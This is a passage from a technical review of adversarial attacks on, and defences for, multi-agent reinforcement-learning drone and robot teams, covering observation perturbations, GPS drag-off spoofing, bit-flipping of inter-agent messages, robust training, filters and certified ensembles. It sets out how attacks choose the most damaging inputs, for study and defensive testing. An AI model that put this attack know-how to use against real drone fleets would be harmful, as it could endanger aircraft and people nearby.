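The study's road intersection task most resembles drone separation. Six vehicles cross without traffic lights, and the safety cost rises when the time to collision between two nearby vehicles is too short. When one vehicle was compromised, an attack that first chose a target action did more damage than one that pushed the input directly towards a higher predicted cost. The attack worked best under the assumption that the other vehicles would make only moderate corrections.

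### What the bound means

The upper bound that Zhu and colleagues prove for one time step of false observations is:

increase in safety cost ≤ 2m²εLc (p + γ/(1 − γ))

Here m is the number of compromised agents and ε is the perturbation budget. L is the fastest rate at which any agent's action probabilities change with its observation. One agent's influence on the safety cost is limited by c, and p is the highest probability that any joint action leads directly to an unsafe state.

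The bound grows with the square of m, the number of compromised agents, because m has two effects. Each false observation shifts one agent's action probabilities by at most Lε, so m of them shift the team's by at most mLε. Changing the actions of m agents can also change the predicted cost by up to m times as much as changing one agent's. Doubling the number of compromised agents therefore quadruples the bound, while doubling the budget ε doubles it.

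For an attack that lasts K steps, the bound is larger by a factor of 1 + γ + … + γᴷ⁻¹, which is about 26 for 30 steps with γ = 0.99. The paper's main text gives a looser bound for continuous attacks, with an extra term that grows with m³ε². The K-step result in the appendix holds without that term, however long the attack lasts.

The measured damage grew much more slowly than the bound. The table shows the rise in safety cost on the robot-hand task, relative to the rise with one compromised agent:

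| | One agent | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| MACPO | 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| WCMASAC | 1 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| HASAC-Lag | 1 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

This doesn't contradict the proof, which gives only an upper bound on the damage. The bound can rise from 100 to 400 while the actual damage goes from 5 to 6. The paper gives no values of L or c for the trained teams, so the size of the bound in these tasks is unknown, and it may be too large to be useful. For example, with L = 10 and ε = 0.06, two compromised agents give mLε = 1.2, although the action probabilities cannot shift by more than 1.

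Measured damage can instead be lower than the worst case. Against the WCMASAC team, with two or three agents compromised, the attack did the most harm at a budget of about 0.06, and a larger budget did not increase the harm. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so a perfect search would do at least as much harm with it. Unless random variation explains the result, the search must have missed some of the most harmful inputs. The worst case lies between the measured damage and the bound.

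### An order for the tests

A tester can start with disturbances that require no knowledge and give the adversary more at each level:

| Test | What the adversary can use | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Only the budget | Untargeted errors of this size can endanger the team |
| Different fixed shifts for each drone (Hadamard) | The number of drones and the format of their inputs | The team is sensitive to inconsistent errors, even from an adversary that cannot read its data |
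| Misaligned observations (Misalign) | The drones' observations | Someone who can read and alter the data could do harm without knowing the policy |
| Stand-in policy (AdapAM) | Observations and actions, plus a simulator to practise in | Keeping the weights secret is not enough protection |
| Full knowledge (MinMax) | The state, the policies and the critics | Harmful inputs exist within the budget |

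The early tests are quick, and a team that fails them needs repair before anyone spends time on the later ones. MinMax takes about 0.6 seconds per time step, so 1,000 flights of 300 steps would take 50 hours if run one after another.

The noise test should include several kinds of noise. Uniform noise shifts each input by only half the allowed amount on average, while noise that randomly shifts every input fully up or down always uses the full amount. Andam and colleagues also include noise that drifts over time, which better imitates a persistent positioning error.

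For the informed tests, Li and colleagues distinguish greedy attacks, which push the agents towards bad actions at the current step, from optimal attacks, which are trained to find the false observations that do the most harm over a whole trial. Either kind can target one agent or all of them, which gives four tests.

The tester should run every level and keep the worst result, because a more informed attack doesn't always do more damage. With one agent of the HASAC-Lag team compromised, random noise raised the safety cost to 37.4, while MinMax with the safety-cost critic raised it to only 35.3. When an informed attack does less harm than noise, its search was probably poor, so its weak result isn't evidence that the policy is robust.

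The false observations must also be physically possible. Most of these attacks change each input separately, but many of a drone's inputs come from the same sensor. In Su and Aouf's design, for example, the policy receives both the distance to an obstacle and the change in that distance since the last scan. An attack that alters only one of them produces an input that no scanner fault could cause and a simple check could reject. A better test alters the scanner reading or the estimated position and recalculates the whole observation from it.

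The main objection to the last test is that it assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the policy, which real attackers rarely have. Andam et al. and Chen et al. call this assumption impractical. Zhu et al. answer that the test audits security in the worst case, and that weaker tests may miss vulnerabilities that it finds.

The reply is convincing on the question of who knows the weights. The designer already has them and can easily use them in testing, and the StarCraft results show that an adversary without them can sometimes do nearly as much damage. If the drones share a policy, anyone who recovers a lost drone may also obtain the network that controls all the others.

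But the reply doesn't justify an unrealistic budget, since almost any team would fail if the adversary could replace its observations completely. If a team fails only the test that gives the adversary full knowledge, it needs more work before flying where someone has a motive to attack it.

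## Training the team to withstand false observations

A team that fails these tests can return to the simulator and practise with false observations, which is the basic idea of robust training. The designer has to decide which false observations to use and how to keep this training from making the drones fly worse when their observations are true. Zongo and colleagues address both problems for their simulated delivery drones, whose position reports can be wrong because of poor GPS reception or spoofing.

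### Corrupting the positions

At each one-second step, the simulator gives a drone either the true traffic situation S or a false one Ξ:

observation = S with probability 1 − R, or Ξ with probability R

Each number in Ξ must stay within its budget κ of the true value. The reward always depends on the true positions, so a drone is penalized for a real near miss even if its observation showed nothing nearby.

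For Ξ, the adversary wants the permitted observation with the lowest estimated value V(Ξ). Searching for it at every step would be slow, so the method treats the critic as a straight line near the true situation:

V(Ξ) ≈ V(S) + Σⱼ gⱼ(Ξⱼ − Sⱼ)

Here gⱼ is the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to input number j. The sum is lowest when every number moves by its whole budget against its slope:

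Ξⱼ = Sⱼ − κⱼ × sign(gⱼ)

Suppose drone A is at the origin and drone B is 150 m east and 80 m north of it. The critic's value estimate rises by 0.002 for each metre that B moves east and by 0.001 for each metre it moves north. With the 60 m budget, the formula places B at 150 − 60 = 90 m east and 80 − 60 = 20 m north, which lowers the estimate by 60 × 0.002 + 60 × 0.001 = 0.18. The shift is 60 m in both directions, even though the slopes differ, because the formula uses only their signs.

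The formula also moves A's reported position towards B, to 60 m east and 60 m north. A's observation now shows B 30 m to the east and 40 m to the south, only 50 m away.

This example also shows how the straight-line assumption can mislead. B's apparent position has moved from north of A to south of it, and a smaller north–south shift would have made the apparent gap only 30 m. Zongo and colleagues prove that, if the critic's slopes change smoothly, the error in the estimated worst value grows at most with the square of the budget. This bound is reassuring for small budgets, but 60 m is large compared with a 100 m separation limit. They also note that their network's slopes can change abruptly, and give a weaker bound for that case.

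### Two phases and two penalties

In the first phase, the drones train with ordinary PPO on true observations. The resulting network is frozen and serves as a teacher. In the second phase, a new policy trains on a mixture of true and false observations, with R taking values from 0 to 0.5. The teacher's critic supplies the slopes throughout, so the weaknesses under attack don't shift while the new policy learns.

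Two penalties use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ:

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵤ p(u) ln[p(u)/q(u)]

Suppose a drone that receives the true observation slows down with probability 0.7, holds its speed with probability 0.2 and speeds up with probability 0.1. With the false observation, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The divergence is about 0.34, and it would be zero if both observations led to the same probabilities.

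The invariance penalty is the divergence between the policy's actions on the true and the false observation. The anchoring penalty is the divergence between the teacher's actions and the new policy's actions on the true observation. Each has a weight of 0.01 in the training loss.

If training requires only invariance, a policy can easily satisfy it by always holding its speed. That policy is useless because it ignores real positions as well as false ones. Anchoring penalizes it because the teacher reacts to traffic.

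### Fewer near misses, under one kind of attack

Zongo and colleagues averaged the results over 100 simulated episodes:

| Corruption rate R | NMACs per episode, ordinary policy | NMACs per episode, robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 0.25 | Near zero | Near zero |
| About 0.25 to 0.35 | Rising steeply | Near zero |
| 0.95 | About 18 | About 5 |

If the team must have almost no near mid-air collisions (NMACs), robust training raises the tolerable corruption rate from about 0.25 to about 0.35. Above that, it reduces the damage but doesn't make the airspace safe. The team was still unsafe at a rate of 0.5, even though training included that rate. When the NMAC count is near zero, 100 episodes are too few to show how rare NMACs are.

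Removing only the anchoring penalty led to many NMACs, even when every observation was true. When only the invariance penalty was removed, the policy did well at low corruption rates but deteriorated sharply above about 0.5, so this penalty seems to matter most under heavy corruption.

Zongo and colleagues compared robust training only with a policy that had none, so a simpler method, such as adding random noise to the positions, might have done as well. They acknowledge this. They also report separation but not journey times, and drones that can only change speed might keep apart by flying more slowly.

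### Does the lowest value cause the most harm?

In the worked example, the formula made B look closer than it was. This is probably typical, because a critic trained to keep drones apart gives low values to crowded situations. The adversary therefore tends to produce false alarms. It avoids missed alarms, in which a dangerous neighbour appears far away, because they have a high estimated value.

Suppose a drone is 150 m behind another and closing in. The values in this table are invented:

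| Gap shown to the drone | Estimated value of the situation shown | Action it provokes | Value of that action at the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m (true) | −1 | Slow down | −1 |
| 90 m | −6 | Slow down | −1 |
| 210 m | −0.5 | Hold speed | −5 |

The formula chooses the 90 m gap, which changes nothing, although the 210 m gap does real damage. To find the most harmful observation, the adversary would have to value the provoked action in the true situation:

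Ξ\* = arg min over Ξ of Σᵤ π(u | Ξ) Q(S, u)

Zongo and colleagues use this sum to measure the loss from a false observation, but not to choose the observation.

False alarms can still be dangerous, for example when a drone brakes in front of another. The ordinary policy's 18 NMACs at R = 0.95 suggest that the chosen observations do considerable harm. However, the robust policy's results apply to those observations and may not extend to missed alarms. A tester could easily check this with the search described earlier that starts from the most harmful action, because there are only three possible actions.

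Invariance may also make a drone respond wrongly to true observations. The penalty trains a drone to treat an apparent gap of 50 m like the true gap of 170 m, but on another day the gap might really be 50 m. The tests show no sign of this problem, since the robust policy performed about as well as the ordinary one on true observations. But if two situations can produce the same observation, no policy can respond correctly to both.

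### When no policy is best everywhere

*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) gives a general result about this difficulty. In its model, each agent has an adversary that knows the true state and replaces it with another from a permitted set. The adversaries try to minimise the team's actual return, so they would choose the missed alarm in the example above.

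For any fixed team policy, a worst possible adversary exists. The adversary can treat the team as part of its environment and solve an ordinary learning problem with the team's reward negated. However, there isn't always a team policy that has the best worst-case return from every starting state.

A drone at the mouth of a corridor shows why. The corridor is either clear or blocked, and the adversary can make either state look like the other:

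| Policy | Return if clear | Return if blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Always fly on | 1 | −10 |
| Always wait | 0 | 0 |

The drone does best by flying on when the corridor is clear and waiting when it is blocked, but it can't reliably do this because the adversary controls what it sees. Randomising doesn't help, since any chance of flying on lowers the return in the blocked corridor.

Han and colleagues prove a similar result for a robust Nash equilibrium, in which no agent or adversary could do better by changing only its own policy. Such an equilibrium doesn't always exist, but they cite He and colleagues (2023), who guarantee one when the adversary's mapping is bijective, meaning that every true state has its own distinct false state. An adversary that always swapped "clear" and "blocked" would satisfy this condition, and the drone could learn to reverse the observation. The guarantee doesn't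 extend to GPS errors, because two different true positions can produce the same reported one.

As an alternative, Han and colleagues propose maximising the worst-case return averaged over the starting states. They prove that a policy achieving this maximum exists if the numbers of states and actions are finite. They look for such a policy by training agents and adversaries against each other, and report better results than existing methods when agents observe false states.

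A policy trained to maximize average return can still crash in rare cases. If the corridor is blocked 5% of the time, always flying on has an average return of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, which is better than waiting, so the "robust" policy crashes in every blocked corridor. If the corridor is blocked 20% of the time, the average falls to −1.2 and waiting is better. A designer who trains this way should therefore include enough dangerous starts and set a separate limit on collisions.

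### How much the long-run bound promises

Zongo and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee for their own method. If the average divergence between the policy's actions on true and false observations is at most B, the expected loss of return satisfies

loss ≤ [γR/(1 − γ)] × Q_max × √(2B)

where Q_max is the largest size that any return can have. With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.35, the first factor is 0.99 × 0.35/0.01 = 34.65.

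Two returns between −Q_max and Q_max cannot differ by more than 2Q_max, so the bound is informative only if it is below 2Q_max. This requires 34.65 × √(2B) < 2, or B below about 0.0017. That limit is very strict, because even a small change in a drone's behavior exceeds it. If a drone chooses between two actions with equal probability on the true observation and with probabilities of 53% and 47% on the false one, the divergence is 0.0018.

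The requirement is even stricter for this task because every reward is zero or negative. Two returns can therefore differ by at most Q_max, so B must be below about 0.0004. The paper doesn't report the value of B reached in training.

Even a small B would cover only the false observations that the formula generates, not every observation within the budget. The bound also limits only the average loss of return, which can be small even if an NMAC occasionally occurs.

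### Smoothing and certificates for single actions

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) combines adversarial training with smoothing. Four simulated agents share a policy and move between cells on an 8 × 8 grid. Each agent observes a 5 × 5 window with three layers, which show obstacles, other agents and the direction of its goal. That gives 75 binary inputs.

In the adversarial part, about 30% of the training examples contain false observations designed to change the agent's action. A frozen network generates them, as in the drone study. When Ahmed let the attacking network change along with the policy, the policy soon settled on nearly fixed actions. Training also includes a search for the small change to the observation that most alters the current policy's action probabilities, and a penalty pushes those probabilities back towards their original values.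 Because this search targets the action instead of the apparent danger, it can find changes that cause missed alarms as well as false ones.

The released policy is the version that performed best under attack in a separate set of trials, rather than the one that performed best without attacks. This selection rule would be easy to add to any of the methods described so far.

Smoothing adds random noise to the observation many times and counts which action the policy chooses. If one action wins with probability p, the majority choice provably stays the same for any change to the observation whose overall length is at most

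radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With σ = 0.10 and p = 0.92, the radius is about 0.14. During training, an extra loss term rewards a larger radius.

The table shows the percentage of agents that reached their goals. The attacked results cover 21 settings, including random sensor noise as well as targeted attacks:

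| Training | No attack | Average under attack | Worst setting | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Adversarial | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Adversarial, with smoothing during training | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| Adversarial, with smoothing added afterwards | 57.5% | 61.4% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

Most of the average gain comes from adversarial training. Smoothing during training adds another 2.4 percentage points on average and 18.3 in the worst setting. Adding smoothing after training failed because the new policy learned from the old policy's trajectories and then reached situations they didn't cover.

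The 2.5% figure, which Ahmed attributes to a one-step attack with a budget of 0.20, is hard to reconcile with another test in the same paper. A longer search with the same budget, repeated from five starting points, still left ordinary PPO with 72.5% success. A more thorough search should normally do at least as much harm, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Both searches are designed to change the agents' actions rather than to stop the team from succeeding, which may account for some of the difference.

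In the repeated test, the best policy reached 82.5%, so its advantage over ordinary PPO was 10 points instead of 75. At a budget of 0.30, the advantage was about 33 points. The methods ranked in the same order each time, so the evidence that the training helps is stronger than the evidence for how much it helps.

The certified guarantees are much weaker than one might infer from the success rates. A radius of 0.141 covers a change of only 0.016 to each of the 75 inputs, while the attacks in the repeated test changed each input by up to 0.30. The radius also doesn't cover a wall appearing in an empty cell, which changes one input by 1.

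A certificate also applies only to the smoothed policy, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the observation. The vote reduced success without an attack to about 65%, so Ahmed recommends using the policy without it, which leaves the policy with no certificate. Finally, a certificate guarantees that an action won't change, not that it is good, and the policy with the largest radius had the worst results in the table.

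### Errors that persist

Zongo and colleagues expect the advantage of their robust policy to shrink when errors persist from one second to the next. Their main example is a drag-off attack, in which the counterfeit signal first matches the real one and then slowly moves the reported position away from the true one. If the reported position drifts at 1 m/s, the error reaches the 60 m budget after a minute without any sudden jump.

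Persistence matters because each command changes the drone's speed by at most 2.57 m/s, so slowing from 20 m/s to the minimum of 7.5 m/s takes five consecutive commands. With independent errors and R = 0.35, the chance that five given observations in a row are all false is 0.35⁵, or about 0.5%, whereas under a persistent attack all five are false.

In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) tested persistent errors on a single drone among moving obstacles. They started with a policy trained against an adversary that controlled part of every action, then exposed it to false observations of increasing strength.

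At each stage, training adjusts the critic to keep its errors distributed as they were at the previous stage. An error is the difference between the critic's prediction and what the next step showed, like the 3.55 in the earlier example. To measure the distance between two stages, the method sorts both sets of errors, pairs them in order, and averages the sizes of the differences. If the errors were 0, 1 and 2 at one stage and 1, 1 and 4 at the next, the distance is (1 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1.

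Sorting the errors discards which situation produced each one, so a critic could match the earlier distribution while making its large errors in more dangerous situations.

With the new method, the drone still reached its goal in about 99–100% of flights under a constant position error, compared with 20–24% for the best of the other robust methods. Ordinary DDPG, the single-agent algorithm on which MADDPG is based, fell well short of the new method but outperformed the other robust methods, so robust training against the wrong disturbance can be worse than no robust training.

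A flight counts as a success here if it reaches the goal within 500 steps, even if it has a conflict. Training never included the position error, but Panda and colleagues chose among three versions of the policy partly by counting conflicts under a constant position error, so this kind of error was not entirely new to the method.

They also simulated a drifting error that makes the drone overestimate its distance from an obstacle. This is a missed alarm, the kind of error that the formula of Zongo and colleagues tends to avoid. Most policies still reached the goal, and the new policy needed up to 22% fewer steps than the best robust alternative. The paper gives no conflict counts for this attack, so it doesn't show whether the shorter flights were safer.

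A theorem in the paper bounds the loss under an unfamiliar attack, provided the critic's errors stay close to those at the last training stage. The designer can check that condition for a simulated attack, but can't know in advance whether it will hold for a new one.

### Switching between robust policies

A designer who trains a single policy must choose how strong a disturbance to prepare for. Panda and Guo instead trained four robust policies, with the adversary controlling 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of each action, and kept an ordinary policy as a fifth option. The best choice depended on the attack. The 20% policy's estimated values shifted least at one attack strength, and the 30% policy's shifted least at most others.

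Discounted Thompson sampling chooses among the policies. It keeps running totals of each policy's successes and failures. A policy is more likely to record a success when false observations shift its estimated values less. The method draws a plausible success rate for each policy from these totals and uses the policy with the highest draw. Policies with little recent data have more variable draws, so the method keeps trying them. At every update, it multiplies the old totals by 0.8, so a result from ten updates ago has about 11% of its original weight.

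In simulated flights under a gradient-based attack, switching produced about 5% more conflict-free paths than one robust method and 10% more than another. The gain is modest. The number of conflicts also varied less with adversarial training than with switching.

The method scores a policy by comparing its estimated values on false observations with an ordinary policy's values on true ones. A simulator provides both kinds of observation, but a drone under attack has only the false ones, so it would have to rely on what the sampler learned beforehand or find another way to measure the shift.

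Panda and Guo leave teams of drones to future work. If each drone switched policies separately, its teammates would face behaviour that changed during the flight, and combinations of policies that had never trained together might coordinate badly. Switching all the drones at once would avoid some of these combinations, but the drones would need a reliable way to agree on the change.

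## Corrupted, forged and missing messages

The training methods described so far protect readings that have a known meaning. An engineer can limit a position error to 60 m and judge whether that limit is realistic. Such a limit is harder to judge for a learned message, which is a list of numbers with no defined meaning. If those numbers normally stay between −2 and 2, a simple check can reject a value of 50, but a false message inside that range will pass the check.

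Ordinary training also doesn't teach the receiving drone to doubt messages. If every message in the simulator is true, the policy never learns what to do when a message conflicts with the drone's own sensor readings.

### Loss, delay, noise and forgery

Messages can fail in several ways, and authentication, the standard security measure, deals with only some of them. It adds a short code to each message, calculated from the content and a secret key. Outsiders without the key can't produce a valid code:

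| Fault | What the receiver gets | What authentication achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, through distance, obstacles or jamming | Nothing | Nothing |
| Delay | A true message about an earlier moment | Nothing, unless the code also covers a time stamp |
| Noise | A message with random errors | The receiver can reject it, which turns noise into loss |
| Forgery by an outsider | A misleading message | The receiver can reject it |
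| Forgery by a compromised teammate | A misleading message with a valid code | Nothing |

The last row matters most for a team. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) points out that encryption does not help if an attacker hacks a team member and alters its messages before they are sent. A broken sensor on a drone that has not been hacked has a similar effect.

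Even short delays can matter. Chiu and colleagues flew real drones at up to 2 m/s and through gaps of 0.2 m. When a teammate is flying at 2 m/s, a report of its position that is 100 milliseconds old is off by 0.2 m, the width of such a gap.

When a message is lost, the software still has to put something into the policy's input. A zero can be confused with a real message. In the earlier example, where drone 2's message was a multiple of its distance to an obstacle, a zero would mean that drone 2 was touching the obstacle. A separate input that marks the message as missing lets the policy distinguish the two cases, provided that it was trained with some messages missing.

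### When messages stop arriving

Some policies can handle gaps in communication that did not occur in training. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested teams of four communicating robots, with 50 runs at each level of message loss. Each robot plans a short sequence of actions and refines it when messages are available. Performance declined gradually as the share of time steps without messages rose. In the example shown with messages missing 95% of the time, only one robot completed the task.

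Dropping messages independently at random is a mild test because the gaps are usually short. *EgoSwarm* (2026), which trains robot swarms on human demonstrations, specifies a test with 30% independent message loss and an extra delay of 100 milliseconds. A jammer could block every message for a minute. A team that depends on messages therefore also needs a test with one long outage that starts at a bad moment, such as just after two drones enter a corridor from opposite ends.

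Much of the research on jamming is about maintaining communication links. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative UAV Relay Networks under Jamming Atatcks*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) train relay drones to choose positions where their links to ground users survive the interference. This may reduce the number of lost messages, but it doesn't show how a navigation policy behaves when messages are lost. According to *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025), reinforcement-learning work in this area typically excludes collisions or assumes idealised communication. There is therefore little direct evidence on whether jamming makes drones with learned policies collide.

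### Changing a few bits

An attacker who can alter messages has more options than one who can only block them. In *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2023) changed only the robots' 16-bit messages. Their adversary has recordings of the robots' observations, messages and actions, and during the attack it can read the observations and intercept every message. It doesn't know the team's weights or rewards.

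As in AdapAM, the adversary first trains a stand-in for each robot. Since it can't see the team's reward, it scores its own success by how unusual the robots' actions become:

adversary's reward = −(1/N) Σⱼ log π̂ⱼ(aⱼ | oⱼ, mⱼ)

Here N is the number of robots, and π̂ⱼ is the probability that robot j's stand-in assigns to action aⱼ after observation oⱼ and messages mⱼ. An action with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3. A critic learns the long-run value of this score, and the adversary learns which bits to flip, with a penalty for each flip. The score is only a proxy for harm, because unusual actions are not always harmful.

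The tests used three tasks in which robots must reach a target:

- In predator-capture-prey, the capturing robots can't see the prey and depend entirely on messages from three others.
- In partially observable predator-prey, each robot sees the prey only at close range.
- In speaker-listener, one robot tells another which of three coloured goals to visit.

The most damage per flipped bit came from changing 7.5% of the bits in the first task, 28.3% in the second and about 8% in the third. For the listener, that is little more than one bit in a 16-bit message. Flipping the same number of bits at random did less harm in every task and almost none in the second, where the chosen flips made robots ignore prey they could see for themselves. Good sensors therefore don't protect a robot if its policy has learned to rely on messages.

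Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on small ground robots at the Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can use remotely. Contact with the target counts as success here:

| Task | Reward, random flips | Reward, chosen flips | Contacts, random flips | Contacts, chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-capture-prey | −0.18 | −0.71 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Speaker-listener | −0.21 | −0.43 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

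Each figure averages only three trials. The summary row for the remaining task repeats the predator-capture-prey figures and does not match the results for individual robots, so it is probably a copying error. The paper's headline figures, rewards 465% lower in simulation and 201% lower on the robots, are hard to interpret because they compare the attack with random flips and the rewards are close to zero. The contacts are clearer evidence that the attack works outside a simulator.

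Wu and colleagues suggest defending messages with a parity bit, which records whether the number of ones in a message is odd or even. It would miss any even number of bit flips, and an attacker who can change the message can change the parity bit too. An authentication code doesn't have this weakness because the attacker lacks the key.

### Finding the most sensitive message

Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, gave an adversary full knowledge of the agents' policies and asked which message it should alter, for which receiver and when. The adversary can alter messages to only one agent at a time, and can change each message by a vector of length at most 1.

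The method measures how steeply a loss L changes with each number in a message, and adds up the sizes of these slopes:

sensitivity of agent i to agent j's message = Σₖ |∂L/∂mⱼₖ|

Suppose drone A receives two numbers from B, with slopes of 0.9 and −0.4, and two from C, with slopes of 0.1 and 0.2. Adding the absolute values of the slopes gives a sensitivity of 1.3 for B's message and 0.3 for C's, so the adversary alters B's message. It picks the receiver with the highest total sensitivity over the messages it may alter, and attacks only when that total exceeds a threshold.

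The choice of L determines what kind of mistake the attack tries to cause. Suppose a drone estimates the value of continuing at 10, slowing down at 9.8 and reversing at 1. An attack that accepts any change of action may only make the drone slow down, which is almost as good as continuing. The "maximum" loss pushes the drone towards the worst action, reversing, which is harder to induce. The "weighted" loss pushes it towards each action in proportion to how much worse that action is than continuing, so 98% of the weight goes to reversing and 2% to slowing down.

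The tests covered five simulated environments, with attacks on roughly 25%, 50% or 75% of the time steps. In a hunting game with diagonal moves, the normal reward was 35.6. At the highest attack rate, it fell to 27.3 when the attacker altered randomly chosen messages to cause any change of action. It fell to 20.8 when the attacker used the weighted loss, and to 17.1 when the attacker also chose the most sensitive messages.

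Ranking the messages did at least as well as choosing them at random in 29 of 30 scenarios. The complete method was the most damaging attack in half of the scenarios, and Standen and colleagues report that it improved on existing attacks by a mean of 42% in those. In the other half, an existing attack did as well or better.

The damage depended heavily on what the agents sent. Some teams shared their raw observations. Others used RIAL, a method in which each agent learns to choose from a short list of messages, here four. The table gives the worst result under any of the attacks:

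| Measure | Shared observations, normal | Shared observations, attacked | RIAL, normal | RIAL, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: agents at the goal, out of 3 | 2.70 | 2.27 | 1.85 | 1.47 |
| Small road junction: collisions | 0.01 | 1.64 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Large road junction: collisions | 0.14 | 22.0 | 0.16 | 0.67 |

RIAL looks much safer partly because the attack budget favours it. Its messages are pairs such as (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at least 2 apart, so a change of length 1 can never turn one valid message into another. A compromised sender, however, could send the wrong valid message. In navigation, RIAL agents also did worse even without an attack, so they may have relied less on their messages.

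When messages come from a fixed list, Standen and colleagues suggest a defence that takes little computation: replacing each received message with the nearest valid one. In this example, that would undo every change shorter than 1, but it would not correct a wrong message that is also on the list.

Light attacks sometimes helped the team. In navigation with shared observations, attacking at a quarter of the time steps raised the reward from 1.56 to about 2. Standen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents were not as well trained as the method assumes. Testing such a team with only light attacks could wrongly suggest that false messages are harmless.

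### Training with missing or altered messages

The most direct fix is to make messages unreliable during training. Dropping them at random is easy, but the drones may depend on a few links that random dropping seldom removes together. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that about 30% of the links carried nearly 70% of the traffic in T2MAC, a method that learns which agents should communicate.

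DMAC trains an adversary that decides at each step which links to block. The adversary is rewarded more when the team's reward is low and when it blocks few links, so it learns to target the important ones. The team then retrains under these blockages and spreads its communication more evenly. Under a learned attack, T2MAC was 48–82% more robust with DMAC than with the comparison methods across four tasks. These percentages measure retained performance and don't translate into collisions avoided.

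Training a team to cope with blocked links requires another round of training, with a separate blocking decision for every pair of agents, and ten drones have 45 pairs. It also prepares the team only for missing messages, not for altered ones. Sun and colleagues trained agents against two learned adversaries that altered messages, but these agents were no more robust than agents trained the ordinary way. They attribute this to the unlimited size of the changes, which leaves the agent no consistent pattern to adapt to.

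A team trained with message loss may also learn to ignore messages. *UC-PSRO* (2026) trained a simulated swarm with MAPPO while increasing the message loss in stages. The swarm's success rate rose from 35% with no loss to 62% when 75% of messages were missing, so the messages were apparently hurting its performance. A hand-written controller that knew the location of the objective succeeded in nearly every trial. Robustness to message loss therefore does not show that a team communicates well.

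Another approach is to predict the missing information. *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss* (2026) trains the predictor to be most accurate where errors would matter to the policy. For a drone, a 1 m error in a teammate's position matters far more when the teammate is 2 m away than when it is 50 m away. The tests covered up to four agents and random message loss. A prediction can't include an event that happened after the last message, such as a teammate's sudden turn, so it should become less useful the longer an outage lasts.

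*EgoSwarm* instead gives a message less influence if it is old, uncertain or received over a poor link. This suits accidental delays and noise, but a compromised sender can send recent false data with low reported uncertainty over a good link.

### Checking messages after training

A filter can screen incoming radio messages before they reach a policy that is already trained. *Trust-Based Information Filtering for Robust Decentralized Execution of Pre-Trained MARL Policies* (Rudzītis and Chiumento, 2025) tests one on three simulated drones flying in a V formation in two dimensions. The drones broadcast their positions and other flight data rather than learned vectors.

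The filter learns what normal flight looks like from about 60,000 examples taken from 100 recorded flights. It describes incoming data by features such as the change since the last step, the difference from other drones' data and the agreement between position and velocity. It compares each new example with its 20 nearest neighbours among the normal examples. If the new example is in a much emptier region than those neighbours, the filter treats it as suspect and replaces it with an estimate from past data.

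Detection was almost perfect, with a score of 0.999 out of 1, but the drones flew only slightly better:

| Fault in the messages | Reduction in formation error |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 9.5% |
| Constant offset | 6.8% |
| Old message repeated | 3.8% |
| Average | 6.8% |

The filter reduced formation error by 7% on average, so an error of 1 m would fall to 93 cm. When the filter recognises a false position, it still has to guess the true one. Averaging past observations worked better than extending the latest trend, probably because drones in formation keep nearly constant positions relative to one another. The same average could be dangerous in crossing traffic. If two drones approach each other at a combined 4 m/s, their average distance over the past second is 2 m greater than their current distance.

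The main advantage is that the policy needs no retraining and the filter needs no examples of attacks. The change in the numbers since the last step was enough for a detection score of 0.997, and it can be calculated without knowing what the numbers mean. The same check might therefore work on learned messages, although these can also change suddenly when there is no attack.

The filter's threshold treats the most unusual 5% of normal data as suspect, so it could discard a true but unusual message, such as a teammate's real position during an emergency swerve. It could also miss a slow drag-off attack, which may look normal throughout. Rudzītis and Chiumento did not test an adversary that imitates normal behaviour, and leave this to future work.

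### Acting on what most message subsets support

Sun and colleagues offer a defence with a mathematical guarantee, the ablated message ensemble, which doesn't try to identify the false message. During training, the policy receives only k randomly chosen messages at each step. In flight, the drone runs this policy once for every possible set of k messages, then takes a majority vote if the proposed actions come from a list, or the median of each number if they are continuous.

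Suppose a drone receives six messages, one of them false, and k is 2. There are 15 possible pairs. Five contain the false message and 10 are clean, so the clean pairs form a majority. That majority disappears as the number of false messages grows:

| False messages out of 6 | Clean single messages, of 6 | Clean pairs, of 15 | Clean triples, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
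| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

With two false messages, only 6 of the 15 pairs are clean, meaning that neither message is false. Single messages would still give a clean majority of 4 to 2, but the policy would then have to act on one teammate's information at a time. Triples fail even with one false message, because exactly half of them are clean, which is not a majority.

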